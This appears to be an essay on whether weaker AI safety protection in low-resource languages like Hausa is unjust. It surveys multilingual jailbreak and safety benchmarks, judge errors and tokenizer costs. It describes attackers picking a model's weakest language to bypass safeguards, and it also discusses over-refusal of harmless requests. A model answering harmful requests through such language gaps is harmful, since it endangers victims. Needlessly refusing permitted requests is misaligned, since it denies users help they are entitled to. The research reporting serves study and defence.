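Some philosophers take a middle position, holding that particular features make an association a matter of justice. Darrell Moellendorf lists four: the association is fairly strong, largely nonvoluntary, subject to human control, and the source of much of the background to people's public lives. A chatbot that someone downloads for fun meets only the condition about human control. A chatbot would come much closer to meeting all four if a Nigerian state made it the only way for patients to book a clinic appointment. Nagel similarly holds that an institution people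 can't avoid joining must offer them better terms.

Even if Nagel is right about foreigners, his argument does not defeat the claims of linguistic minorities at home. He holds that members of a political community owe one another equal status. A Spanish speaker in Texas lives under the same government as an American developer, and Hausa, Yoruba and English speakers in Nigeria also share a government. Their claims are mainly against the state, because Nagel applies justice to the laws behind private dealings and doesn't expect citizens to treat each other equally within them. The Texan could ask why American law lets a company sell her a product that protects her less than it protects English speakers, and a Hausa speaker could ask the same about Nigerian law.

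Oddly, on this view a Hausa-speaking citizen in Houston has a claim to equal treatment, while her sister in Kano, who uses the same model, has none. In practice the difference may not matter much, because making the model safer in Hausa for one sister mostly makes it safer for the other.

### Security for everyone

The Frontier Model Forum warns that someone who wants to misuse a model can choose which language to use. Suppose a model refuses 98 percent of harmful requests in English, 95 percent in each of 48 other languages and 60 percent in one more. The average across the 50 languages is 94 percent, but someone who knows the model's weakest language can use it and be refused only 60 percent of the time.

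If a model will help with a weapon when asked in a poorly protected language, that weakness endangers everyone, and everyone benefits when the developer fixes it. On this view, no one receives a smaller share of protection than anyone else. The weakness is a security flaw that the developer should fix out of ordinary prudence, and calling it unfair only makes the fix sound like charity toward speakers of small languages.

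The argument has the practical advantage of giving companies a reason to act even if they don't care about justice. It also holds for weapons, but its defenders are wrong to extend it to all harm.

| Harm | Who suffers it | Are English speakers at similar risk from a failure in Hausa? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a weapon or a cyberattack | Possible victims anywhere | Yes |
| Scams, rumors and slurs in Hausa | Mostly Hausa speakers | Hardly |
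| Dangerous advice to the person asking | That person, and often her family | No |

When the model gives the mother in Kano a wrong dose, no attacker is involved and nobody in Leeds is in danger. She still gets less protection than an English speaker would, which is the kind of inequality the security argument was supposed to rule out.

Harm to third parties is also unevenly spread. A scam in Hausa can only deceive people who read Hausa. Sahebi and Formosa note that the most powerful tools for detecting AI-generated content are trained mainly on English, so they are more likely to catch material that targets English speakers. They add that English-speaking countries may also attract more attacks, which makes the overall balance hard to estimate. They cite Facebook's role in the 2017 atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar as an example of how bad the damage can be where defenses are weak.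 Facebook is a social network, not a chatbot, but the harm in that case fell on a particular group.

Sahebi and Formosa count harm from heavy use of AI, such as the total effect of false statements in countries where everyone has a chatbot, as a matter of safety, and harm from poor access as a matter of justice. The wrong dose fits neither description well, because the mother has access and isn't a heavy user. The AI she has access to is less safe, and it seems this could be both a failure of safety and an injustice.

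The two views of the problem also lead developers to act differently. A security team could make the model refuse every request in Hausa that mentions chemicals. This would close the weak point, but a farmer could no longer ask in Hausa how to store pesticide. The team would also have little reason to work on languages the model barely understands, since misusers get no useful help in them, even though ordinary users may get the worst advice in those languages. Some models fail most often in English, so the weak point that security teams should worry about is not always in a small language.

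Anyone who claims the gap is only a security matter would need evidence that nearly all the harm from unsafe replies in Hausa comes from deliberate misuse that could hurt people anywhere in the world. Getting that evidence would require counting unsafe replies in real use and sorting them by who was hurt.

### Lighter filtering as more freedom

A higher rate of unsafe replies, which the arguments so far have treated as a loss, may sometimes be a gain. English-language models hedge, lecture and refuse, which many adults find irritating or worse. Researchers can measure part of what users lose as Safety Cost, which is how often judges find a model more helpful without safety training than with it when the requests are sensitive but harmless. If the filters are lighter in Hausa, a woman who asks about contraception may get a straight answer where an English speaker gets a paragraph of caution,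 and a journalist may get help drafting a harsh piece about a governor.

People who worry about who defines harm have a reason to doubt that the gap is an injustice. If a company in California wrote the rules, weaker enforcement in Hausa leaves Hausa speakers less constrained by foreign rules. On this view they are freer, and closing the gap would subject them to censorship they never asked for.

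A filter can let more harmful requests through because someone set it to be more permissive, or because it is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 sensitive requests, 100 harmful and 900 harmless.

| Filter | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 10 | 45 |
| Hausa, more permissive | 30 | 9 |
| Hausa, less accurate | 30 | 135 |

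Both Hausa filters let through three times as many harmful requests as the English one, so a test that used only harmful requests would give them the same score. The permissive filter gives Hausa speakers some extra freedom, but the inaccurate one exposes them to more dangerous answers while also refusing more of their harmless requests, and the woman who asks about contraception is worse off in both respects. When protection is weak because the model was trained on little Hausa text, the inaccurate filter seems more likely.

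Even the permissive filter falls somewhat short of what a defender of freedom should want, because nobody in Kano chose it or can turn it off. A developer that valued its users' freedom would let adults in every language pick a stricter or looser setting. Freedom for the person asking can also harm others, as when the extra answers include slurs against a neighboring ethnic group. And some protection doesn't involve filtering, such as recognizing a message about suicide. A model that misses the message doesn't give the person who wrote it any more freedom.

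To test the freedom argument, researchers would therefore have to send matched harmful and harmless requests in both languages, count how many harmful ones were answered and how many harmless ones were refused, and have native speakers judge whether the answers were useful. They would also have to ask Hausa speakers whether they want the lighter filter. If harmless requests were refused clearly less often in Hausa, and the answers were just as good, the argument would have force for topics where the only person at risk is an adult who knows the risk.

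### Waiting for better models

A gap may also close without special effort. Models improve quickly, and a new one often handles a language better than its predecessor even if nobody worked on that language. If the gap between English and Hausa will be small in two years, a developer could reasonably spend its money on making the next model better for everyone rather than on hiring a large team to patch a model it is about to replace. On this view, the gap is a stage in the spread of a new technology, like the years when only cities had electricity.

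Whether a gap is shrinking depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose the rate of unsafe replies falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent in English and from 10 percent to 4 percent in Hausa. The difference has dropped from 8 percentage points to 3.5, but a Hausa speaker now runs eight times the risk of an English speaker, up from five times. Someone who cares about equality may therefore object to a change that would please someone who cares about absolute safety.

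Better models also attract more users. If Hausa speakers sent a million risky messages when 10% of replies were unsafe, and send five million now that 4% are, the number of unsafe replies rises from 100,000 to 200,000. A falling rate therefore doesn't guarantee that fewer people get hurt, though the rise isn't necessarily bad, since the number of good replies has grown too.

A developer that wants to wait for safety in other languages to improve has to show that it will improve without extra work. Gaps may have narrowed in the past because companies hired reviewers and wrote tests in more languages, in which case the trend is a reason to keep doing so. To find out, researchers would need to give several generations of models the same requests, have the same native speakers judge the responses, and compare languages that got special attention with similar ones that didn't. Few developers publish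 enough about their multilingual safety work for this comparison.

If the comparison showed that gaps close by themselves, a developer would have a good reason to avoid expensive work that will soon be obsolete. That reason would not justify skipping cheap measures in the meantime, such as a warning in Hausa that the company has not tested the model's medical advice, because the mother whose child has a fever can't wait for the next release.

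### What depends on the facts

Nagel's argument depends on what justice is and on the absence of a world state, so no test of a model could refute it, and the size of the gap does not affect its strength. The nonworseness claim is also a matter of principle, but a developer can use it only if the service leaves Hausa speakers better off than they would have been without it, which only evidence about their lives can show.

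According to the security argument, nobody is treated unfairly because weak safeguards in one language endanger everyone. The premise is true of weapons, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The appeal to freedom depends almost entirely on how often models refuse harmless requests in Hausa, and the appeal to future models on how fast the gap is closing. Both also depend on models being less safe in Hausa than in English, which is true of only some models.

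## Whether protection is weaker outside English

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach got past GPT-4's safeguards less than 1 percent of the time in English and 79 percent of the time in low-resource languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Recent tests mostly find much smaller gaps. Protection still tends to be weaker outside English, but some models give unsafe replies most often in English, and flaws in the tests can create or hide a gap.

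### How large the gap is now

Lemofouet and colleagues found that, across the studies they reviewed, safeguards consistently failed more often in languages with fewer resources. The studies vary a lot in quality, so some are worth examining individually.

AI safety institutes and similar government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, France, the UK and several other places ran one of the more careful tests, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to override a model's instructions. Singapore's institute, which led the exercise, tested two open models on them, Mistral Large and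 Gemma 2. Human annotators then judged whether each reply was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

Of one model's replies, 85.1 percent were judged acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's, and every language came within about 10 to 15 percent of English. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged behind English despite having plenty of data, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. A reply had to be relevant to count as acceptable, so part of the gap may come from irrelevant replies rather than harmful ones.

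These averages combine results that favor English with results that favor other languages. Both models did about as well overall in French as in English, but in French they did 6 to 8 points better on one set of questions about private information and 8 to 10 points worse on attempts to override instructions. Across all the privacy prompts, English was about 8 percent below the best other language for one model and 14 percent below it for the other. The Korean study examined 127 attempts to override instructions that had succeeded in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English.

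Scores also differed between the two models, by as much as 31 points in some categories in Kiswahili. Neither model is recent, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported the exercise in February 2025.

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a gap of similar size in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The model gave no unsafe replies to 75 prompts in English. When given the same prompts in five other languages, it gave between 5 (Tagalog) and 8 (Swahili and Bengali) unsafe replies per language, for a total of 35 out of 375 (9.3 percent). But no unsafe replies in 75 attempts is compatible with a true English rate of almost 5 percent, so the real gap could be a good deal smaller. Software also did all the translating and labelling. The highest figure for Yoruba,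 24 percent on one type of prompt, comes from six replies that no Yoruba speaker has checked.

Faruna's *LSR* reports the largest recent gap. A Google model's refusal rate fell from about 90 percent in English to 55 percent in Yoruba, 50 percent in Igbo, 40 percent in Hausa and 35 percent in Igala, which has about 2 million speakers. However, the English prompts stated their harmful aim bluntly, while the others placed it in a local cultural setting, so the test changed the wording as well as the language. The program that counted refusals searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as compliance and exaggerate the gap. It also treated very short replies as refusals, which could have the opposite effect. The model may well be less safe in these languages, but the test does not reliably measure the difference.

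Among languages with plenty of data, the gap is usually small. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) scored 14 models from 0 (full compliance with harmful requests) to 1 (refusal) on 2,680 prompts in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. The twelve models whose replies could differ by language scored on average 0.03 lower on the full set than on the English prompts alone. Since English made up a quarter of the full set, the difference between English and the other three languages was about 0.04. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to about 0.49 in the others. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models were slightly safer outside English.

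The remaining two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores because filters outside the models blocked every prompt before it reached them. Users of those services therefore had equal protection against these prompts in all four languages. The scores don't measure how the models themselves would respond, or how many harmless messages the filters would also block.

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models before and after safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. In a substantial portion of the non-English results, safety training protected users less than it did in English and also reduced helpfulness more. Weaker protection therefore doesn't necessarily bring the more direct answers that people who see lighter filtering as freedom might hope for.

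### Inconsistent replies

Some researchers measure whether a model behaves the same way in every language, instead of how often it fails. For *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) wrote 500 English prompts about matters such as caste, religion, health and politics in South Asia. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Urdu and Odia. Ten models answered every translated prompt, and GPT-4o labelled each of the 60,000 replies as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

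For a given model, all twelve language versions of a prompt got the same label only 12.8 percent of the time. Full agreement would be rare even for a fairly consistent model. One that gave its usual label 85 percent of the time in each language, independently, would match in all twelve only 14 percent of the time. The measure also counts a refusal in Hindi and a safe answer in Odia as a disagreement, though neither is harmful. On a looser measure, 63.3 percent of the prompts labelled harmful in English also got a harmful label in most of the other languages.

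Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found more safe replies in Hindi and Marathi than in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi, which fits the usual pattern. Differences between models were far larger. Grok-3 gave unsafe replies about 1 percent of the time, and Qwen 1.5, an older and much smaller model, about 50 percent. The study's main results don't include the rate of unsafe replies in English, so they can't show whether South Asian languages have less protection than English. Disagreement between languages doesn't settle this, because when a model's English and Telugu replies get different labels, either could be the unsafe one.

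A model can also be unsafe when its answers agree across languages. *HerHealthEval* (2026) describes models that sort women's health messages by urgency. After extra training in several languages, one model labelled about 173 of 174 messages that called for a doctor as routine, in both French and Arabic. Before that training, it had made this mistake a little under two-thirds of the time. Its French and Arabic labels now agreed 99 percent of the time because it was giving nearly everyone the same wrong answer, so a test that measured only consistency would have shown an improvement.

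### Models that are least safe in English

The strongest evidence against a simple answer comes from *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which analyzes 1.9 million replies from 16 models. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and most were the companies' smaller, cheaper ones. Zhang and colleagues ran each model at up to four settings, which mainly control how random its writing is, giving 61 configurations. Each configuration responded to 315 harmful prompts ten times in each of ten languages: English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese.

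Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe replies most often in English: all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek's model and 2 of Anthropic's 5. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so counting models is more informative. With one setting per model, 6 of the 16 models were least safe in English. As earlier research would predict, OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

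The difference was large for Grok, whose configurations gave unsafe replies to 22.0 percent of English prompts and 12.3 percent of Bengali ones. Among versions that don't reason step by step before answering, the rates were 35.4 and 18.8 percent. DeepSeek's reversal matters less in practice because its overall rate of unsafe replies was only about 3 percent. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of prompts and replies from the models that did worst in English. Typically, the English reply complied in detail, while the reply in a low-resource language was a short refusal.

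They then repeated the analysis with 3,080 prompts from XSafety, a second set of harmful prompts, in ten languages, six of them new. Of the 53 configurations, 22 were least safe in English, the same number as before. The match is partly a coincidence, because eight OpenAI configurations joined the group and eight Grok ones left it. The second test confirms that some models do worst in English, but which ones do depends partly on the prompts.

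Results for another Grok model point the other way. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, tested ten leading models with attempts to get round their safeguards, 450 for each of ten countries. Native speakers helped choose requests that reflected local harms, such as frauds based on a country's housing system. Some of the success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | United States (English) | India (Hindi) | Spain (Spanish) | UAE (Arabic) | Average of ten countries |
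| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4 | 48.7 | 50.2 | 63.8 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4 | 36.7 | 45.8 | 78.4 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 21.1 | 5.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 35.8 | 48.2 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0 | 93.1 | 96.4 | 68.7 | 92.0 |

Grok 4.20 was by far the safest on the American prompts, and Llama 4 Maverick was safest on the Emirati ones. The success rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Choi and colleagues kept only attempts that had already worked on another model. Each country had its own prompts in only one language, so the test can't show whether the Arabic prompts succeeded more often because of the language or because of what they asked for. None of the ten languages is low-resource.

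Nobody has explained why some models do worst in English. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers correlational evidence that models process harmful requests in low-resource languages differently from English ones, but that would help explain why protection is weaker in those languages, not why it is sometimes weaker in English. Zhang and colleagues consider whether prompts written in English might work better in English. They think this is unlikely because the effect should then appear in every company's models, and it doesn't.

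### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A model's failure rate in Javanese depends on how safe the model is in general, how hard the prompts are, and what Javanese adds. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Their formula is

probability of a safe reply = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

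| Term | What it measures | Varies by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| θ | The model's general safety | Model |
| δ | How much safer the model is in this language than in English (negative if less safe) | Model and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | Prompt |
| γ | How much harder the language makes every prompt, for every model | Language |
| τ | Any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language | Prompt and language |
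| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | Prompt |

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50 percent when the model's safety and the prompt's difficulty are equal, and more when safety is greater. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero.

Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 2. In English, the formula gives σ(2 × (1 − 0.5)) = σ(1), or a 73 percent chance of a safe reply. In Javanese, the model might be slightly less safe (δ = −0.3) and the language slightly harder for all models (γ = 0.2). Then θ + δ and β + γ both equal 0.7, and the chance falls to 50 percent. If this prompt is also unusually hard in Javanese (τ = 1), the chance falls to 12 percent. A developer could respond to the negative δ by training the model more in Javanese. A high τ is a reason to check the prompt first, since it may be badly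 translated.

Zhang and colleagues call τ the "cross-lingual safety gap", but it is narrower than the protection gap, which also reflects δ and γ.

The replies alone cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the language (γ) and how much from individual prompts (τ), because raising γ by 1 and lowering every τ by 1 would predict exactly the same results. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts that behaved similarly in all ten languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. In simulations, this worked well when some prompts were harder than in English and others were easier. But when half were harder and none were easier, 60 percent of the chosen prompts should have been excluded, which is worse than choosing at random. So the estimates of γ and τ could be misleading if low-resource languages generally make prompts harder. The finding about English is more reliable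 because it also appears in the raw failure rates.

Excluding the 40 reference prompts, the estimates of τ show that 44 percent of prompts in Javanese and 34 percent in Swahili were harder than in English even after allowing for the language's overall effect, compared with 17 to 27 percent in the other seven languages. The hardest prompts tended to concern weapons or physical crimes such as theft.

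Models' replies to the same prompt also varied more between attempts in low-resource languages. A test that sends each prompt once can easily miss this. If a prompt gets an unsafe reply in two attempts out of ten, a single try will probably make it look safe, but the unsafe replies will appear across thousands of users. A model can therefore have a lower average failure rate in Javanese than in English and still be less predictable in Javanese.

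Such a formula can help predict which replies will be safe in a language that hasn't been tested. When Zhang and colleagues left out one language and predicted its results from the other nine, the formula ranked a randomly chosen safe reply above an unsafe one 87.5 percent of the time. This worked because largely the same models are weak and the same prompts are hard in every language. Without data from the missing language, the formula could not estimate that language's own effect on safety. A developer could use it to choose which prompts to try first in Yoruba, but would still have to test them to measure that effect.

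### Faults that create or hide a gap

Translation errors in the test prompts can distort the measured gap between languages. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of the translated prompts for Zhang and colleagues and found noticeable problems in 106 (11 percent). One Bengali translator had turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Explaining how to warm a car is harmless, but a judge may still record the reply as unsafe, which would create an apparent gap between Bengali and English. A garbled prompt can also hide a gap, if the model would have complied with a clear one. Bad translations seem to produce some of the most extreme results, but translation quality explained only about 1 percent of the variance in τ overall.

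Even a good translation can change what a prompt means to the reader. In a sample of 30 well-translated prompts with extreme values of τ, native speakers found cultural mismatches in 12, including references to the FBI and American Social Security numbers. In the joint test, a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested harmful behavior for Canadian testers working in Cantonese, because the copyright had already expired in Canada.

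Some prompts in the main set that Zhang and colleagues used are harmless. One asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as benign or mostly benign. If a model refused the credit card question in English but answered it in Swahili, a count of refusals would show weaker protection in Swahili, even though the Swahili speaker got the better reply. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between ambiguity and τ, so these prompts probably distort overall failure rates more than they distort the differences between languages.

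Incomprehension is harder to detect. It probably explained Qwen3 32B's low harm rate in Yoruba, and it could in principle explain Grok's better results outside English too. To check, Zhang and colleagues had another model look for replies suggesting that Grok had not understood the language, then removed them and recalculated the rates:

| Language | Unsafe replies | Replies showing incomprehension | Unsafe replies after correction |
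| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

English was still 6 to 10 points worse than the others, so outright failure to understand doesn't explain the difference. But the check counted any refusal of a harmful request as genuine. If Grok had recognized only the word for a weapon in a Javanese message and refused on that basis, the reply would have passed. Adding harmless Javanese messages that mention weapons would help detect this, because a model that refuses on a single word would refuse those too.

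Choi and colleagues made a similar distinction in their scoring. When an attempt to get round the safeguards failed, their judge recorded whether the model had recognized the harmful intent and refused, or had given an irrelevant or incoherent reply. The ten leading models almost never gave incoherent replies. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models developed for particular countries. Seven of these looked fairly safe, since attempts succeeded less than 35 percent of the time, but four of the seven gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals.

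Only 8 percent of the attempts succeeded against CroissantLLM, a French and English model, but the model scored close to chance on a general-knowledge exam. Across the 27 models, those with lower success rates tended to give more incoherent replies (a correlation of −0.81). Part of that correlation is arithmetic, since a reply counted as incoherent can't also count as a success. Still, ranking these models by success rate alone would have put some of the least capable near the top for safety. The test didn't cover whether leading models are equally coherent in low-resource languages.

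*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) avoids the problem of broken language in another way, by giving a model ready-made answers and measuring which one it assigns the higher probability. The model writes nothing, so clumsy grammar can't distort the result. But users read what a model writes, and a model may assign the safe answer a higher probability without being able to produce one in Yoruba.

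Automated judges may be the most serious source of error, because most large tests use another AI model to label the replies. In the joint test, people disagreed with the automated judge on 18.9 percent of Japanese replies and 15.0 percent of Telugu ones. Often the reply opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge labeled it acceptable because of the warning. In Kiswahili, the judge did not label a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

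In the Japanese team's test, people found 81 of one model's 400 replies unacceptable, and the automated judge missed 40 of them. It also missed 19 of the other model's 30 unacceptable replies. It never rejected a reply that people had accepted. If the institutes had relied on the judge, the first model's failure rate in Japanese would have appeared to be 10 percent instead of 20 percent.

Zhang and colleagues' judge, GPT-5.2, did better. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its agreement with human evaluators was 0.96 in English, but only about 0.73 in Bengali and Chinese and 0.74 in Javanese. These figures come from just 30 replies per language, and for most languages the evaluators relied on Google Translate. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as judge, GPT-4o mini's measured rate of unsafe replies rose from 6.6 to 9.7 percent, a change as large as some of the gaps these tests are meant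 to detect.

Human judges aren't perfectly reliable either. Four Korean reviewers in the joint test often disagreed with each other, and one sometimes gave a different answer when shown the same reply again. The reviewers could also see which model had written a reply and what the automated judge had decided, which may have influenced them.

### Results in developers' own reports

Developers publish little that would let an outsider check these findings for a particular language. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reportedly found minimal differences across seven languages, none of them low-resource. The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers seven languages. Hindi and Arabic are the closest of these to languages that safety training might neglect, but both have a great deal of text online. Small differences among such languages are plausible and fit Naphade's results,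 but they are weak evidence about Hausa or Javanese, which have much less data.

Google's single multilingual figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is even harder to interpret. If a new model became 5 points safer in each of ten large languages and 20 points less safe in one small language, the average across the eleven would still improve by almost 3 points. OpenAI's general-knowledge results in 14 languages don't measure a protection gap.

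### From failure rates to harm

A safety test measures how often a model gives unsafe replies to messages that researchers chose. The number of people harmed also depends on how often real users send such messages, whether they act on the replies, and what other help they have.

Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 2 percent of risky messages in English and 6 percent in Swahili. If one in 1,000 English messages is risky but only one in 5,000 Swahili messages is, then a million messages in each language produce 20 unsafe replies in English and 12 in Swahili. Swahili users as a group get fewer unsafe replies, but a Swahili speaker who sends a risky message is three times as likely to get one. Both facts matter to a theory of justice, but a safety test measures only how often risky messages get unsafe replies, not how often people send them.

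The tests also differ from most of what people write, because nearly all the prompts are single messages and most imitate someone who wants to do harm. They don't resemble the student in Ibadan who mentions hurting herself halfway through a long conversation about her exams. Choi and colleagues came closer to her case in a separate test, in which users unknowingly planned something that would break a local taboo or law. The ten leading models detected the problem 83.2 percent of the time when the user raised it directly, but 49.9 percent of the time when it was a passing detail in a larger request. The Rate for passing details ranged from 69.5 percent for American prompts to 37.7 percent for Indian ones. Offending a host is much less serious than missing a sign of suicide, but avoiding either mistake requires a model to detect something the user hasn't pointed out.

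Incident reports would show what happened to people, but they are likely to undercount incidents in the languages where protection is weakest. A dangerous reply in English is more likely to reach a journalist, a lawyer or a reviewer at the AI company. If a company knows of no incidents in Hausa, its Hausa replies may be safe, or it may have nobody who reads Hausa complaints.

Companies could learn more from their own usage data by sampling conversations in each language, removing names, and paying native speakers to label the replies. A company would need about 1,100 risky conversations in each language to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a 2 percent and a 4 percent rate of unsafe replies. Faruna's test had 14 prompts per language and the Llama test had 75.

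If one conversation in 1,000 is risky, reviewers would have to read more than a million to find that many, so the company would need software to pick them out. Software that misses a larger share of risky conversations in Yoruba than in English would make Yoruba look safer than it is. Reviewers could correct for this by also reading a random sample of the conversations the software passed over.

The company would still see only the conversation, but clinics, poison centers and crisis lines sometimes learn what the person did next. If they asked patients and callers whether they had consulted a chatbot, and in which language, researchers could begin to connect unsafe replies to injuries. Researchers would also need to know how many people used chatbots in each language without coming to harm, because clinics see only the cases that went wrong.

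## Whether speakers of other languages also get worse service

Most messages to a chatbot carry no risk. The student in Ibadan probably asks about her coursework far more often than she mentions hurting herself, so the quality of ordinary replies matters to her nearly every day. The best models now do well on exams in many languages, but speakers of low-resource languages probably still get worse service. Developers publish little that shows how much worse.

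### Exam scores

Developers usually measure ability across languages with multiple-choice exams. Global MMLU (GMMLU) is a general-knowledge exam in 42 languages, from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. MILU covers English and ten Indian languages and tests knowledge that depends on local culture. In September 2026, Anthropic reported these average scores, in percent correct:

| Exam | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
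| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMMLU, 42 languages | 94.0 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 89.0 |
| MILU, 11 languages | 93.0 | 92.9 | 92.1 | 89.3 |

Like an average safety score, an average of 94 percent can hide a large gap. Ten of the 42 languages could score 85 percent and the rest 96.8, and the average would still be 94. Anthropic's documentation for its 2025 models gave figures for individual languages. On a similar exam, the best of those models reached about 98 percent of their English score in Spanish, 90 percent in Swahili and 80 percent in Yoruba. Newer models have probably improved on the Yoruba figure, but the averages don't show by how much.

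Translated questions also test little local knowledge. In June 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a third exam, INCLUDE, whose questions come from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. The model averaged 90.5 percent, compared with 93.2 on GMMLU. INCLUDE may be harder, so the difference is weak evidence of a lack of local knowledge. Still, a model could explain photosynthesis correctly in Hausa but get Nigerian tenancy law wrong, and a translated exam would miss that error.

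For *AfroBench*, Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2025) tested models in 64 African languages on 15 kinds of task, including writing and translation. They found large gaps between English and African languages on most tasks, and models did better in the African languages with more text to learn from. Those models are now out of date, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current ones. The range of tasks is still a good reason to take the result seriously. GMMLU and MILU use only multiple-choice questions, which don't test whether a model can write Igbo well enough to help someone with a letter to her landlord.

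Anthropic also ran the models on the exam at their maximum effort setting, so the scores show what they can do with more computing than most everyday replies probably get. If a model needs that extra effort more in Yoruba than in English, the scores will understate the gap between the two languages in ordinary use.

### What the same sentence costs

Companies that sell access to a model through software usually charge by the token. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. To build the vocabulary, developers commonly start from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the adjacent pairs that occur most often in a large sample. Since the sample contains a lot of English, common English words end up as single tokens. A common Yoruba word may stay in three or four pieces because it was too rare in the sample.

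Spelling adds to the cost. A plain "e" takes one byte, but the Yoruba letter "ẹ" takes three, and an accent to mark its tone takes two more. Many people leave out the dots and accents when they type, which probably saves tokens but makes the text more ambiguous: *ọkọ* is a husband, *ọkọ̀* is a vehicle and *ọkọ́* is a hoe.

Better tokenizers can narrow the difference a lot. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in May 2024, it compared its new tokenizer with the old one on the same short greeting in 20 languages. The Gujarati greeting went from 145 tokens to 33 and the English one from 27 to 24, so Gujarati went from needing 5.4 times as many tokens as English to needing 1.4 times as many. None of the 20 languages came from sub-Saharan Africa.

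Claude Fable 5.1 costs $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1*. Suppose a clinic uses it to answer 10,000 questions a month, and that in English each question takes 500 tokens and each reply takes 400. The monthly bill depends on how many more tokens the clinic's language needs:

| Tokens compared with English | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
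| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | $50 | $200 | $250 |
| 1.4 times as many | $70 | $280 | $350 |
| Twice as many | $100 | $400 | $500 |

The ratio of 1.4 is for Gujarati in OpenAI's test, and Anthropic's tokenizer may give a different one. The ratio of 2 is only an illustration. To calculate a real bill for Hausa, someone would have to run the same texts in Hausa and English through the current tokenizer.

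Length limits, like per-token prices, disadvantage speakers of languages that need more tokens. Fable 5.1 can write at most 128,000 tokens in one reply, so the longest reply in a language that needs twice as many tokens for the same content contains half as much. Most chat app users don't pay by the token, but speakers of these languages may reach the limit sooner if their plan restricts usage.

A company could fairly reply that it charges everyone the same price for the same computing, and that longer token sequences take more computing. But the company also chose the tokenizer, and the Gujarati example shows how much of the difference can come from that choice. On the argument for equal protection, even a small surcharge for writing in one's first language would need a justification. On the sufficiency view, the surcharge matters mainly if it stops the clinic from offering the service.

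### What safety training takes away

Safety training can make a model less helpful, and it may do so more in some languages than in others. A simple comparison of replies can't show this, because a poor answer in Thai may come from the safety training or just from the model being bad at Thai.

In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter separate the two by comparing each model with an altered copy that has lost most of its tendency to refuse. Both versions should be about equally good at Thai, so a difference in helpfulness should come from the safety training. The measure is

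Safety Cost in language L = P(the altered copy's reply is more helpful than the original's, in language L)

and the extra cost of a language is its Safety Cost minus the Safety Cost in English.

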